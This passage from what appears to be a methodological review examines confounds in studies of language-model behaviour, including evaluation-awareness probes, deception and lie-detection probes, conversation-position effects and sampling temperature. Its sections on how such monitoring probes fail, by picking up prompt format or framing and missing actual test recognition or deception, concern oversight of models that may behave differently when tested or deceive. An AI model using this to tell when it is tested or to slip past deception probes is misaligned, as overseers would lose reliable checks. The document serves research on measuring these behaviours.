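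Changing a question's content can also change how much the model knows about its subject. In anchoring experiments, people who see an arbitrary number before making an estimate move their estimate towards it. The anchor had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's typical answer to general-knowledge questions, but on questions about invented quantities the model gave estimates close to the anchor. The model had no other information about the invented quantities, so relying on the number in the prompt was reasonable, and the difference doesn't show that familiarity had been hiding a bias. To isolate the effect of recognising a test, the new questions would need to be unfamiliar as test material but still ask about things the model partly knows.

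These results support controlling for difficulty by writing several new versions with the same structure as the original and comparing how hard they are without the manipulation. Running every version with and without the experiment's name also shows whether the model needs to be told what the experiment is. The models Salecha and colleagues tested identified a personality survey from five questions, so a model may still recognise a test when the name is left out.

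### Benchmark format in evaluation-awareness probes

Probes for evaluation awareness are supposed to detect whether a model represents a prompt as part of a test. Researchers usually train them on benchmark questions and ordinary user messages, which differ in subject, format and style as well as in purpose. A probe can therefore separate the two sets of prompts without detecting whether the model represents either as a test.

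Devbunova examined this with a 2×2 design that crosses a prompt's purpose (test or ordinary use) with its format (benchmark or conversational). The benchmark questions came from MMLU, GSM8K and the school science benchmark ARC. The ordinary messages came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. For ordinary messages in benchmark format, Devbunova had DeepSeek-V3 select suitable ShareGPT messages and rewrite them as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The openings of MuTual dialogues stood in for conversational tests.

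The probe was a logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations at the last token of each prompt. Devbunova trained one version in the standard way, on benchmark questions and ordinary messages only, and another on all four groups. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each version classified as tests, using activations from layer 24:

| Prompts | Standard training | Training on all four groups |
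|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| MuTual openings | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary user messages | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User messages in benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe classified none of the ordinary messages as tests in their original form, but 94.5% of them after they were rewritten in a benchmark format. The rewriting preserved each user's basic request, so the change in classification must come mainly from the format. Formal language doesn't explain the change, because rewriting messages in an academic tone without changing their structure left the figure at about 0%. The results were almost identical in the other layers Devbunova reports.

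In its first rewrites, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in answers, which benchmark questions do not normally include. Before Devbunova removed these, the probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests. The answers had therefore been hiding part of the effect of format, and the first version of the control would have made the standard probe look better than it was.

The crossed training data reduced the error on rewritten messages from 94.5% to 7.2%. Devbunova interprets this as a sign that the probe learned the purpose of a prompt, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence against the standard probe. The crossed version was trained on rewritten messages, and its test prompts came from the same four groups. It could have learned to distinguish prompts by source, separating MMLU, ARC, GSM8K and MuTual from ShareGPT. The MuTual openings leave out the original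 reasoning task, so little except their style or length would mark them as tests.

Another result makes this explanation more likely. Devbunova applied both probes to 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, and neither probe classified any of them as a test. The prompts come from tests but resemble requests that a malicious user might send. A stronger check would train the probes on some datasets of tests and ordinary messages, then measure their accuracy on different datasets.

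These results all come from linear probes on one model with 8 billion parameters. Devbunova finds that training a probe on benchmark questions and user messages cannot show whether the probe detects a representation of being tested, but does not claim that models lack such a representation.

### How a probe depends on its training prompts

The wording that presents a task as a test or as real use can determine the result, even when the task text is identical. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six framings that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, and placed the same tasks in all of them. Subtracting a model's mean activations under an ordinary framing from those under a test framing gives a direction. Pairing each test framing with each ordinary one gives 36 directions per model, which should all represent the same concept.

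Noël scored each direction on a separate set of 400 prompts using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary one, where 0.5 is chance. The final score is the largest distance from 0.5 in any layer. Earlier researchers correlated this score with model size to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested.

Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, that correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 depending on the pair of framings. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Changing only the ordinary framing moved it from +0.94 to −0.82. A correlation over four models is normally very unstable, but these trends were not just noise from the choice of scoring prompts. When Noël split the 400 prompts in half, the slopes for the different framings agreed closely between the halves (a reliability of 0.874). Both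 signs also appeared in two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2.

Directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical. Those from different pairs averaged only 0.37. Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Much of the rest came from an interaction, in which different framings ranked the models in different orders. More scoring prompts therefore hardly help, as the formula for the reliability of a comparison between models shows:

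G = M / (M + F/k + I/n + E/(kn))

M is the variance between models, F is the variance from the interaction of models with framings, I is the variance from their interaction with the scoring items, and E is the remaining variance. The number of framings is k, and the number of blocks of items is n. With one framing and one block, G is 0.018. Adding blocks without limit raises G only to 0.021, because F/k does not shrink, whereas adding framings without limit raises it to 0.541.

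The conventional standard for G is 0.80, which these four models would not reach with any number of framings. About nine framings would be enough if the models differed as much as published scores suggest, and Noël calculates ten for OLMo-2. These numbers depend on a few small models and on framings that Noël deliberately made different, so they are not general requirements. But a researcher who uses only one framing cannot tell how much the result depends on it.

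The scoring prompts also contain a domain confound, because the tests are artificial multiple-choice questions and the ordinary prompts are real users' requests. A classifier given only the words in each prompt separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.595 for prompt length alone. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated a test, while "write" and "message" indicated ordinary use. A high probe score on these prompts is therefore weak evidence that the model represents being tested.

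Noël also argues that framing explains why two earlier studies, by Chaudhary and colleagues and by Manek, found opposite relationships with model size. The range of correlations shows that framing could cause such a disagreement, but the two studies also used different models. The upward trend that Chaudhary and colleagues reported weakened only from 0.600 to 0.561 after the one correction Noël could apply, which accounted for choosing the best layer.

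### Role-play and recitation in lie-detection probes

Lie-detection probes often learn from examples in which the instructions reveal the correct label. If a model is told to be honest in all the truthful examples and to deceive in all the false ones, the probe can succeed by detecting the instruction. To see how much this matters, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 replies from three models in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. The models answered factual questions either as a normal assistant or as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

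In the original replies, the system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's message) perfectly predicted whether an answer was true. Von Klinski and colleagues removed this clue by placing both the true and the false answer after the same character's prompt. They also tested whether probes confuse truth with obedience. In one example, the model had to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the probe had to rank "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, above "[11]". These are some of the AUROC values for Llama 3.3 70B, where values below 0.5 mean that the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful:

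| Probe's training data | Original prompts | Same character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and deceptive role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, including some that break instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

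The first two probes looked useful with the original prompts but did worse than chance when the system prompt no longer revealed the answer. The DolusChat probe hardly changed, which fits its training data, where true and false examples follow the same prompts. It still failed the obedience test almost completely, so removing one confound from the training data did not remove the others.

The control with shared prompts introduces other confounds. When the model plays a flat-earther, a true answer disobeys the character's instructions and is less probable than the false answer the model would normally give in that role. The drop from 0.901 to 0.328 therefore does not measure the effect of the system prompt alone. Von Klinski and colleagues tested separately for probability, obedience and the character's beliefs, and every earlier probe failed at least one of these tests.

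Their own probe, in the last row, was trained on simple facts in several formats. In some examples, the instructions required a false answer, so the true answer broke the instructions and was improbable. Its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, because its training examples separated truth from obedience. The score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, since none of them appeared in its training data. But there are probably other confounds. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored nearly perfectly on all three separate tests but only 0.171 with shared character prompts, so something the tests did not cover must explain that failure.

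In *Position*, a paper calling for stronger evidence in studies of human-like misbehaviour by AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two existing deception probes on false statements made without intent to deceive. In these examples, the model spoke sarcastically, gave wrong answers in a game, played an alien or a medieval peasant, recited a deceptive line as an actor, or translated one. Both probes often classified such replies as deceptive. Gupta and colleagues recommend matching deceptive and honest examples on topic, length, tone and style, and adding honest examples that share the surface features of deception.

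Whether these classifications are errors depends on what the probe should detect. Gupta and colleagues count a medieval peasant's false statement as honest, because the character has no intention of misleading anyone. von Klinski and colleagues count a medieval physician's false statement as a lie, because it contradicts what the model would say as a normal assistant. A probe that flags such a statement would therefore raise a false alarm in the first study and make a correct detection in the second. Matching the topics and styles of the examples can't settle this disagreement, because the researcher has to decide how to label role-played falsehoods before training or testing the probe.

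## How position in a conversation changes behaviour

A model can answer two questions differently even when they match in topic, length and wording, because one opens a conversation and the other comes after five turns. The hypothetical study of refusals had this confound because it put the prompts worded as tests at turn one and the ordinary prompts at turn six.

Position covers at least five properties that tend to change together. The turn number rises and the history gets longer, and added text alone can lower accuracy or shorten a model's reasoning. Much of the history consists of the model's own earlier replies, including any mistakes in them. The history also has a tone, which might be friendly or full of refusals. The information needed for the answer may also have arrived piece by piece instead of all at once.

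Turn number is the hardest of these to isolate, because a sixth turn can't exist without five earlier ones. A researcher can still hold the amount of text fixed, for example by presenting the same 2,000 tokens of history as one exchange or as five. The other four properties can vary while the turn number stays the same.

### Which conversations reach turn six

Logs of real conversations add a selection problem, because the conversations that reach turn six are not a random sample of those that began. Suppose a model refuses 2% of ordinary requests and 30% of borderline ones at every turn, and people with borderline requests keep talking for longer (all figures are invented):

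| | Ordinary requests | Borderline requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations at turn one | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Conversations at turn six | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Refusal rate at turn one | 2% | 30% | 4.8% |
| Refusal rate at turn six | 2% | 30% | 13.2% |

The overall refusal rate nearly triples, although position has no effect on how often the model refuses either kind of request. Comparing turn six with turn one of the same 150 conversations solves this particular problem, because the refusal rate is then 13.2% at both turns.

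That comparison fails if the model's replies influence who stays. Suppose a model refuses a random 20% of all requests and users leave after any refusal. Every conversation that reaches turn six then has no refusals in its first five turns and a 20% chance of one at the sixth, so the refusal rate within these conversations would seem to jump from 0% to 20%. If users instead stayed only to rephrase refused requests, refusals would seem to fall. Users also choose their next question based on the last reply, so later questions differ from earlier ones. Experimenters avoid these problems by fixing the number of turns in advance and randomising each question's position.

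### Splitting one task across several turns

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, compared giving models a task all at once with giving it in pieces over several messages. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks for six kinds of task, such as writing code and solving mathematical word problems. In the full condition, the model got the original instruction in one message. In the split condition, the first message gave only the general goal, and each later message added at most one detail. For example, in one problem a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to make 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before the boy is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers over the next few turns. In the concatenated condition, the model got all the pieces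 as a bulleted list in one message.

Laban and Hayashi ran 15 models ten times on each instruction in each condition. Splitting reduced scores by an average of 39% relative to the full condition, whereas models in the concatenated condition kept 95.1% of their full score. These are GPT-4.1's scores on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Task | Full | Concatenated | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
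| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Function calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Word problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The concatenated condition contains the same pieces as the split one, so lost information and changed wording cannot explain most of the drop. Small models are a partial exception, since three of them lost 8% to 14% of their score from concatenation alone.

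This control does not show which part of the conversation lowers performance, because the concatenated and split conditions differ in the number of turns, the total length, the model's own replies and the order of the information. Laban and Hayashi suggest that models propose a complete solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely too heavily on that first attempt. The two reasoning models they tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

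In a further condition, the simulated user ended a split conversation by repeating every detail in one message. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 with concatenated instructions, 59.1 with split ones and 76.6 with split ones followed by the recap. Because the recap contained everything the model needed, the remaining 14-point gap from the concatenated score most plausibly comes from the earlier conversation. The 17.5-point gain from the recap is harder to interpret, because the recap also gave the model one more attempt.

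A split conversation ended as soon as the model answered correctly. The drop is more striking because the model had several chances to succeed. But only conversations with earlier failures lasted until the final turn, so comparing accuracy at turns two and six in these transcripts would repeat the selection error described above.

Splitting also made the results less repeatable. The 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction fell by an average of 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. A study that compares early and late turns may therefore need more runs of the late turns to reach the same precision.

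Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, used 414 of these tasks to test eight models, including recent commercial ones. Splitting a task lowered mean accuracy by 36.30 percentage points, from 91.73% to 55.43%. In another condition, the user also asked two clarifying questions about one requirement without changing it, and accuracy fell by a further 4.43 points. The table shows how much the results differed between code and database queries (accuracy in %):

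| Model and task | One message | Split | Split, with clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, code | 96 | 93 | 92 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, code | 98 | 95 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, code | 97 | 88 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, database | 94 | 43 | 39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, database | 93 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, database | 94 | 42 | 46 |

GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash lost only 3 points on code when they received the task in pieces, but more than 50 on database queries. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent progress in coding through conversation explains the difference. The effect of position therefore depends on the domain, and a study that uses only coding tasks could conclude that position hardly affects the strongest models.

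The clarifying questions lowered Claude Sonnet 5's score on code by another 30 points and slightly raised its accuracy on database queries. A researcher who fills the early turns with harmless-looking clarification could accidentally create a large difference. Some of these failures may be due to the scoring, because Chen and colleagues counted only the final reply. A model that wrote a complete program earlier and only a fragment at the end would fail.

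In a third version, the user proposed a change to the task and then withdrew it, which lowered accuracy by 8.06 points compared with the ordinary split conversation. Chen and colleagues also put the task, the proposal and the withdrawal in a single message. This lowered accuracy by 7.52 points compared with stating the task alone, so nearly all of the drop can occur without extra turns. If they had tested the withdrawn proposal only in conversation, the effect of its content would have looked like an effect of position.

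### How earlier verdicts affect later ones

Developers sometimes have a model judge many items in one conversation, because this uses fewer tokens than starting afresh for each item. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested whether the earlier verdicts affect the later ones. Twelve models gave yes-or-no judgements about code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier judgements. In the histories, 90% of the verdicts were "yes", 90% were "no", or half were each. Temkit reports the size of the shift as Cohen's d, which is the mean shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts:

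| Judgement | Mean shift | Cohen's d | 95% interval for d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this code ready for production? | −0.111 | −0.25 | −0.31 to −0.19 |
| Is this meal a healthy choice? | −0.024 | −0.13 | −0.19 to −0.04 |
| Is this comment appropriate? | −0.031 | −0.12 | −0.23 to 0.01 |

A mean shift of −0.111 is a change of about 11 percentage points in how often the model gives a particular answer. Temkit interprets the negative values as a movement towards "no". Across the three domains, adding a history changed the model's most common answer in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. The shift was about twice as large for items the model had answered very inconsistently in fresh conversations as for items it had always answered the same way.

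The direction of the shift is less certain than its existence. For histories that were balanced or mostly "no", Temkit's formula measures the change in the probability of "no", so a negative score should mean fewer "no" answers. The paper treats it as meaning more. A follow-up experiment on code review supports the reading that follows from the formula. It recorded the probability of "yes" directly on two small models, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B. That probability rose from a baseline of 0.13 or 0.14 after every history tested, including those that were mostly "no", so the verdicts of at least these two models did not simply follow the tone of the history.

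The mean shift was −0.113 after histories that were mostly "no" and −0.101 after balanced ones. Regardless of the sign, nearly all of the shift came from having any earlier judgements in the conversation. To isolate tone, a researcher should therefore compare against a balanced history of the same length rather than an empty conversation.

The size of the effect is also uncertain because the scoring software could not interpret 7% of the replies. Depending on what those replies meant, the overall d of −0.17 could be from −0.03 to −0.32. Temkit recommends a fresh conversation for each item, which removes the problem whichever direction the verdicts shift. If the items have to share a conversation, it advises mixing those likely to get a "yes" with those likely to get a "no".

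### Whether the effect grows with every turn

Several results suggest that much of the change in a model's behaviour happens early in a conversation, so estimating a constant loss per turn may not correct for position. Laban and Hayashi rewrote 31 instructions so that each could be given in one to eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with two pieces, and further splitting made little difference. Temkit found about the same average shift after 5 earlier judgements as after 50, although Llama 3.2 3B's probability of "yes" kept rising between 5 and 50.

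Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More*, argue that drift settles at an equilibrium. They compared three open models with GPT-4.1, which read the same conversation and knew the user's original goal. At each turn t, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities:

Dₜ = Σᵧ qₜ(y) log(qₜ(y)/pₜ(y))

Here qₜ(y) is the probability that the tested model gives to token y, and pₜ(y) is the probability that GPT-4.1 gives to it. Like Jensen–Shannon divergence, it is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Over conversations of 8 to 10 turns, it fluctuated around a different level for each model but did not grow steadily. Dongre and colleagues estimated this level by fitting

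Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ + ηₜ

where ηₜ is noise. If b is negative, the divergence tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low, and the two tendencies balance at D* = −a/b. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated equilibrium was 20.4. Reminding the model of the user's goal during the conversation lowered it to 17.6.

A negative b is weak evidence that something pulls the model back. If the divergence were pure noise around a constant mean, a lower value would usually follow a very high one, and b would be about −1. The flat curves are better evidence that the divergence did not build up over these few turns. Ratings from a judge model also stayed stable or improved slightly, which suggests that reply quality did not fall. But the divergence measure misses errors that both models make. GPT-4.1 read the same history, so a passage that misled both models in the same way would not increase their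 divergence.

Chen and colleagues tested four models on split tasks with up to four added rounds of clarification. The first round caused the largest average drop in accuracy, but accuracy generally kept falling with further rounds. After four rounds, it was 8.13 points lower than with none. When each round contained a withdrawn proposal instead, the loss after four rounds was 20.77 points.

These results are compatible if behaviour changes a lot early in a conversation and less later, depending on what the additional turns contain. Four withdrawn proposals give the model four wrong values it might use, while further turns about the same goal may add little that competes with the task. A linear correction for turn number would then underestimate the change between turns one and two and overestimate the later changes. Treating each turn as a separate category avoids assuming a linear effect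 but requires more data.

### Asking the same question at each position

The most direct way to measure the effect of position is to ask the same question at turn one, turn two and so on, filling any earlier turns with neutral conversation. The question has to make sense by itself, because if it relied on the history, later positions would also give the model more of the information it needed.

*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether earlier conversation affects the quality of a model's answers. It placed questions from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, at the end of conversations with up to eight user turns. Each model answered each question both there and with no earlier conversation, and a judge model chose the better answer. If the earlier conversation made no difference on average, the answers given after it would win 50% of the time. They won 40.2% of the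 time for GPT-5 Chat, 42.0% for GPT-4.1, 47.6% for GPT-5.2 and 53.2% for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model.

One older GPT-4 model wrote all the replies in the history, so every model under test continued the same conversations. Graf and colleagues also limited the conversations to eight turns and about 4,700 tokens so that differences in how well models handle long texts would not confound the results. However, the earlier turns were not strictly neutral because they covered related topics, which could give a model helpful background or lead it to leave out things it appeared to have said already.

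Reply length may explain part of the difference. A judge may prefer longer answers, and a model may write less when earlier turns have covered some of the subject. Graf and colleagues corrected for length in a second comparison, where each answer competed with a fixed reference answer to the question alone. GPT-4.1's win rate was then almost the same with a history (82.5%) as without one (83.4%), but GPT-5 Chat's still fell from 88.5% without a history to 83.5% with one. Where they broke results down by turn, win rates declined as the conversations got longer.

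Using another model's replies in the history can change the result. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write every reply except the last and a second model write the last one. They compared this with conversations in which the second model wrote everything, testing all 72 ordered pairs of nine models. On Multi-IF, a three-turn test in which each turn adds requirements such as a keyword to include or a word limit, the effect of the switch on the success rate ranged from a loss of about 8 percentage points, when Claude Haiku 4.5 followed GPT-5 nano, to a gain of 13, when GPT-5 nano followed Claude Sonnet 4.5.

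The turn number and the user's messages were the same in each comparison, so the difference must come from who wrote the earlier replies. However, Khraishi and colleagues note that the score also reflects how well the first model met the early requirements, so some of the difference may not be an effect on the last reply. On CoQA, a reading-comprehension test where they scored only the last answer, scores changed by at most about 4 points. The 95% interval excluded zero for 18 of the 72 pairs on Multi-IF and 16 on CoQA. If switching had no effect, chance would produce about 4 such pairs on each test.

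Repeating a question in fresh conversations measures how much the answers vary when the history does not change. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) used this as a control when studying how a model's earlier answers affect its confidence. Three models answered a question and then received four neutral follow-ups, such as a request for more detail. In the control condition, they answered the original question five times in separate conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points over the five turns of a conversation, but by 0.4 points between the first and fifth fresh answers. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, stated confidence changed by less than one point in both conditions.

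The study is too small to establish much. Each model received the follow-ups for only 15 questions, five in each of three domains. The fall in Claude's confidence had a p-value of 0.029, which would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three models (a threshold of about 0.017).

In the control condition, Gemini's calibration error, the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy, also fell from 0.327 on the first repetition to 0.005 on the second and stayed near zero. This should not happen, because a model remembers nothing between fresh conversations and so its second answer should not differ systematically from its first. Harshavardhan interprets the drop as a natural improvement that a continuous conversation prevents. A fault in how the study scored or recorded the answers is more likely, and it would cast doubt on the other calibration results too.

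### Replaying conversations with edited replies

A researcher can test how much a model's own replies matter by editing them in a finished conversation, keeping the user's messages, and having the model answer the last message again. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, did this with five models and the split tasks from Laban and Hayashi's study. In 2,973 conversations, they replaced every reply before the last one with "Acknowledged". The mean score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1.

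In the same study, the five models scored between 0.137 and 0.224 lower with split instructions than with full ones, and removing the content of their replies recovered only about a seventh of the average gap. Removing the content raised scores by 0.223 on function calls but lowered them by 0.133 on code. Earlier drafts of a program may help a model write the final version, while an early guess at a function call may mislead it.

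Replacing whole replies with one word also makes the history much shorter. To test whether this explained the gain, Li and colleagues repeated the placeholder until each replacement was as long as the original reply. Among the 264 conversations they ran in both forms, short replacements raised the score by 0.069 and length-matched ones by 0.068. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.039 to 0.035, so the shorter history is a poor explanation for the improvement. The control does not fully isolate the effect of content, because they matched length in words instead of tokens and a long run of one repeated word is unusual text.

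In a procedure they call Turn Surgery, they also replaced one reply at a time and let the model rewrite all the later replies. They used 237 conversations in which splitting the task had lowered the score. Replacing a reply left the final score unchanged in 57.6% of cases, raised it in 31.5% and lowered it in 10.8%. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement helped. Replies closer to the end were not more influential, since the correlation between a reply's distance from the final request and the effect of replacing it was −0.005.

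The selection of conversations inflates these figures. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, every selected conversation had failed, so the new score could only be the same or higher. Each conversation had about six replays. If an unedited replay succeeded 15% of the time, six independent replays would produce at least one success in 62% of conversations. Models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Li and colleagues compared the edited replays with the original conversations instead of with unedited replays, so the 63.7% could include many conversations that would have improved without the edits.

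Li and colleagues took the edit with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations and ran it twice more to check whether the effect was stable. In 43 cases, the result fell into the same category (helped, harmed or made no difference) in all three runs. This suggests that the edits probably have real effects, but measuring how common those effects are would require an unedited replay.

Replay also leaves out how users would have reacted to the edited replies. In the original conversations, a simulated user chose and worded each message based on the replies so far. A real user might have responded to a different reply by correcting a mistake, repeating a detail or giving up. A message that answers the model's question may make no sense once that question has been replaced with "Acknowledged". In causal terms, the user's messages are a mediator that replay holds fixed. Li and colleagues state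 that their estimates exclude any effect that works through the user.

Some recent models make edited replays harder to run. Anthropic's Claude models return their reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks", which an application sends back with the rest of the conversation at each turn. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, developers cannot turn thinking off on this model, and its thinking blocks work only if the system prompt, the tools and every earlier message stay the same. A change to any of these may or may not produce an error. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, it produces an error for every account, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*.

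Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that editing a conversation invalidates the thinking blocks that come after the edit. A researcher who changes the reply at turn two therefore can't reuse the recorded reasoning from turn three onwards. Anthropic lets developers choose to have these blocks removed. The request then succeeds, but the model answers without seeing them.

The edited conversation then lacks some of the earlier reasoning as well as the original reply. A fair comparison therefore needs an unedited replay with the same reasoning removed. This isolates the effect of the edit, but only for a model that cannot see its earlier reasoning, and the effect may be different in ordinary use. If the model instead writes all the turns after the edit again, as in Turn Surgery, its new reasoning matches the edited conversation. The researcher still has to remove the reasoning behind the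 replaced reply, or the model could read how it reached an answer that is no longer in the conversation.

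## How sampling temperature changes a measured rate

A model can refuse two sets of prompts at different rates if the sampling temperature differs, even when the sets match in length, topic and position in the conversation. Researchers often lower the temperature to make results more repeatable, but this also changes the average refusal rate. For example, a model can refuse the same prompts 30% of the time at one temperature and never at another.

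### The temperature formula

For every possible next token i, the model computes a score zᵢ, called a logit. The software divides each logit by the temperature T and applies softmax, the function that also converts attention scores into shares:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1, the formula gives the model's unmodified probabilities. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the logits, so probable tokens become more probable and improbable ones become rarer. A higher temperature does the reverse. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software treats that setting as a request for greedy decoding.

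Suppose a single token decides whether the model refuses or complies, and that it refuses with probability p at temperature 1. At temperature T, the probability of refusal is

p(T) = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

If p is 30% and T is 0.5, the exponent is 2, and the result is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 15%. Under greedy decoding it is 0%, because complying is the more probable option. Other starting values give these results:

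| Refusal probability at T = 1 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 30% | 23.0% | 15.5% | 0% |
| 45% | 42.9% | 40.1% | 0% |
| 55% | 57.1% | 59.9% | 100% |
| 90% | 95.8% | 98.8% | 100% |

If a model refuses each of 100 borderline prompts 30% of the time at temperature 1, a researcher who runs the same prompts at temperature 1 in one condition and temperature 0 in the other will find refusal rates about 30 points apart.

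Using the same temperature in both conditions removes this confound, but the size of the effect still depends on that temperature. Suppose a change of wording raises the refusal probability from 10% to 30% on every prompt. The effect is 20 points at temperature 1, about 14 points at 0.5 and zero under greedy decoding. This is one way a difference can be significant at temperature 0.7 and vanish at 0, as Lin warned.

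Greedy decoding can also exaggerate a difference. If one model refuses a prompt 45% of the time and another refuses it 55% of the time, they behave almost alike, but under greedy decoding the first never refuses and the second always does. In this two-option case, the greedy refusal rate over a set of prompts is the share of prompts on which refusal is the more probable option, regardless of the margin.

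Real replies often take hundreds of draws, so the two-option formula is only a rough guide. Suppose that at temperature 1 a reply begins with "Sure" 40% of the time, "I" 35% of the time and "Sorry" 25% of the time, and that the model complies after "Sure" and refuses after the other two. The refusal rate is 60%, so the two-option formula predicts 100% under greedy decoding. But greedy decoding always picks "Sure", the most likely opening, so the model never refuses.

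Small changes per token also accumulate. If every token in a 200-token reply has a 1% chance of sending the reply off course at a temperature of 1, 87% of replies go off course at some point. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the chance per token to about 0.01%, by the two-option formula, and 2% of replies go off course. The real effect is probably smaller, because many improbable tokens are harmless synonyms and a model can recover from a bad one.

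### Lowering the temperature to reduce error

A low temperature looks like a cheap way to reduce noise, because a model that always gives the same answer needs to answer only once. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it. Miller treats the questions in a test as a sample from a larger population of possible questions. If a model answers n questions K times each, the variance of its average score is

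Var = (B + W/K) / n

B is the variance between questions, which exists because a model does better on some questions than on others. W is the average variance between a model's answers to the same question. Asking each question more times reduces the second term, but only adding questions reduces the first.

In Miller's first example, the questions are true or false, and the model answers each with a single token. At temperature 1, its probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, which makes B equal to 1/12 and W equal to 1/6. At temperature 0, the model is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the other half. W falls to zero, but B triples to 1/4. For a test of 1,000 questions, the formula gives these standard errors:

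| Method | B | W/K | Standard error of the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, one answer per question | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1.58 points |
| Temperature 1, six answers per question | 1/12 | 1/36 | 1.05 points |
| Temperature 1, exact probability of the right answer | 1/12 | 0 | 0.91 points |
| Temperature 0, any number of answers | 1/4 | 0 | 1.58 points |

With one answer per question, lowering the temperature does not change the standard error. It turns all of the variance within questions into variance between questions, so the researcher can no longer reduce it by asking the same questions again.

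Miller's second example shows how a lower temperature can bias the result. The model's probability of answering correctly ranges evenly from 1/3 to 1 across questions, so its average score at temperature 1 is 2/3. At temperature 0, the model is right on every question where that probability exceeds 1/2, and its average score rises to 3/4. The variance between questions rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16, but with one answer to each of 1,000 questions, the standard error would still fall slightly, from 1.49 to 1.37 points. A researcher who wanted the score at temperature 1 would report a narrower interval around a value that is about 8 points too high.

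Miller recommends using the exact probability when the answer is a single token, and repeating each question until W/K is much smaller than B when the answer is longer. In the first example, going from one answer per question to two reduces the total variance by a third, and going to six reduces it by five ninths. Repetition can't reduce it by more than two thirds.

Temperature matters less than the examples suggest for a model that is nearly certain of most answers. If its probabilities are almost all close to 0 or 1, neither B nor the average score changes much. The 8-point difference is also an error only if the researcher wants to know how the model behaves at temperature 1. Miller makes an exception for studies of a model at the lower temperature, which an application might use.

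The argument is weaker for paired comparisons, because pairing already removes much of the variance between prompts. Suppose a change of wording adds 5 points to the refusal probability of each of 1,000 prompts, and the original probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 95%. With one sampled reply per prompt in each condition, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Under greedy decoding, refusal becomes the more probable option on about 5.3% of the prompts, so the estimated effect is about 5.3 points, with a standard error of only 0.7. Matching that precision by sampling would take about seven replies per prompt in each condition. But the greedy estimate is close to the true effect only because the probabilities are spread evenly. If they all lay between 0% and 40%, refusal would not become the more probable option on any prompt, and both the estimated effect and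 its standard error would be zero.

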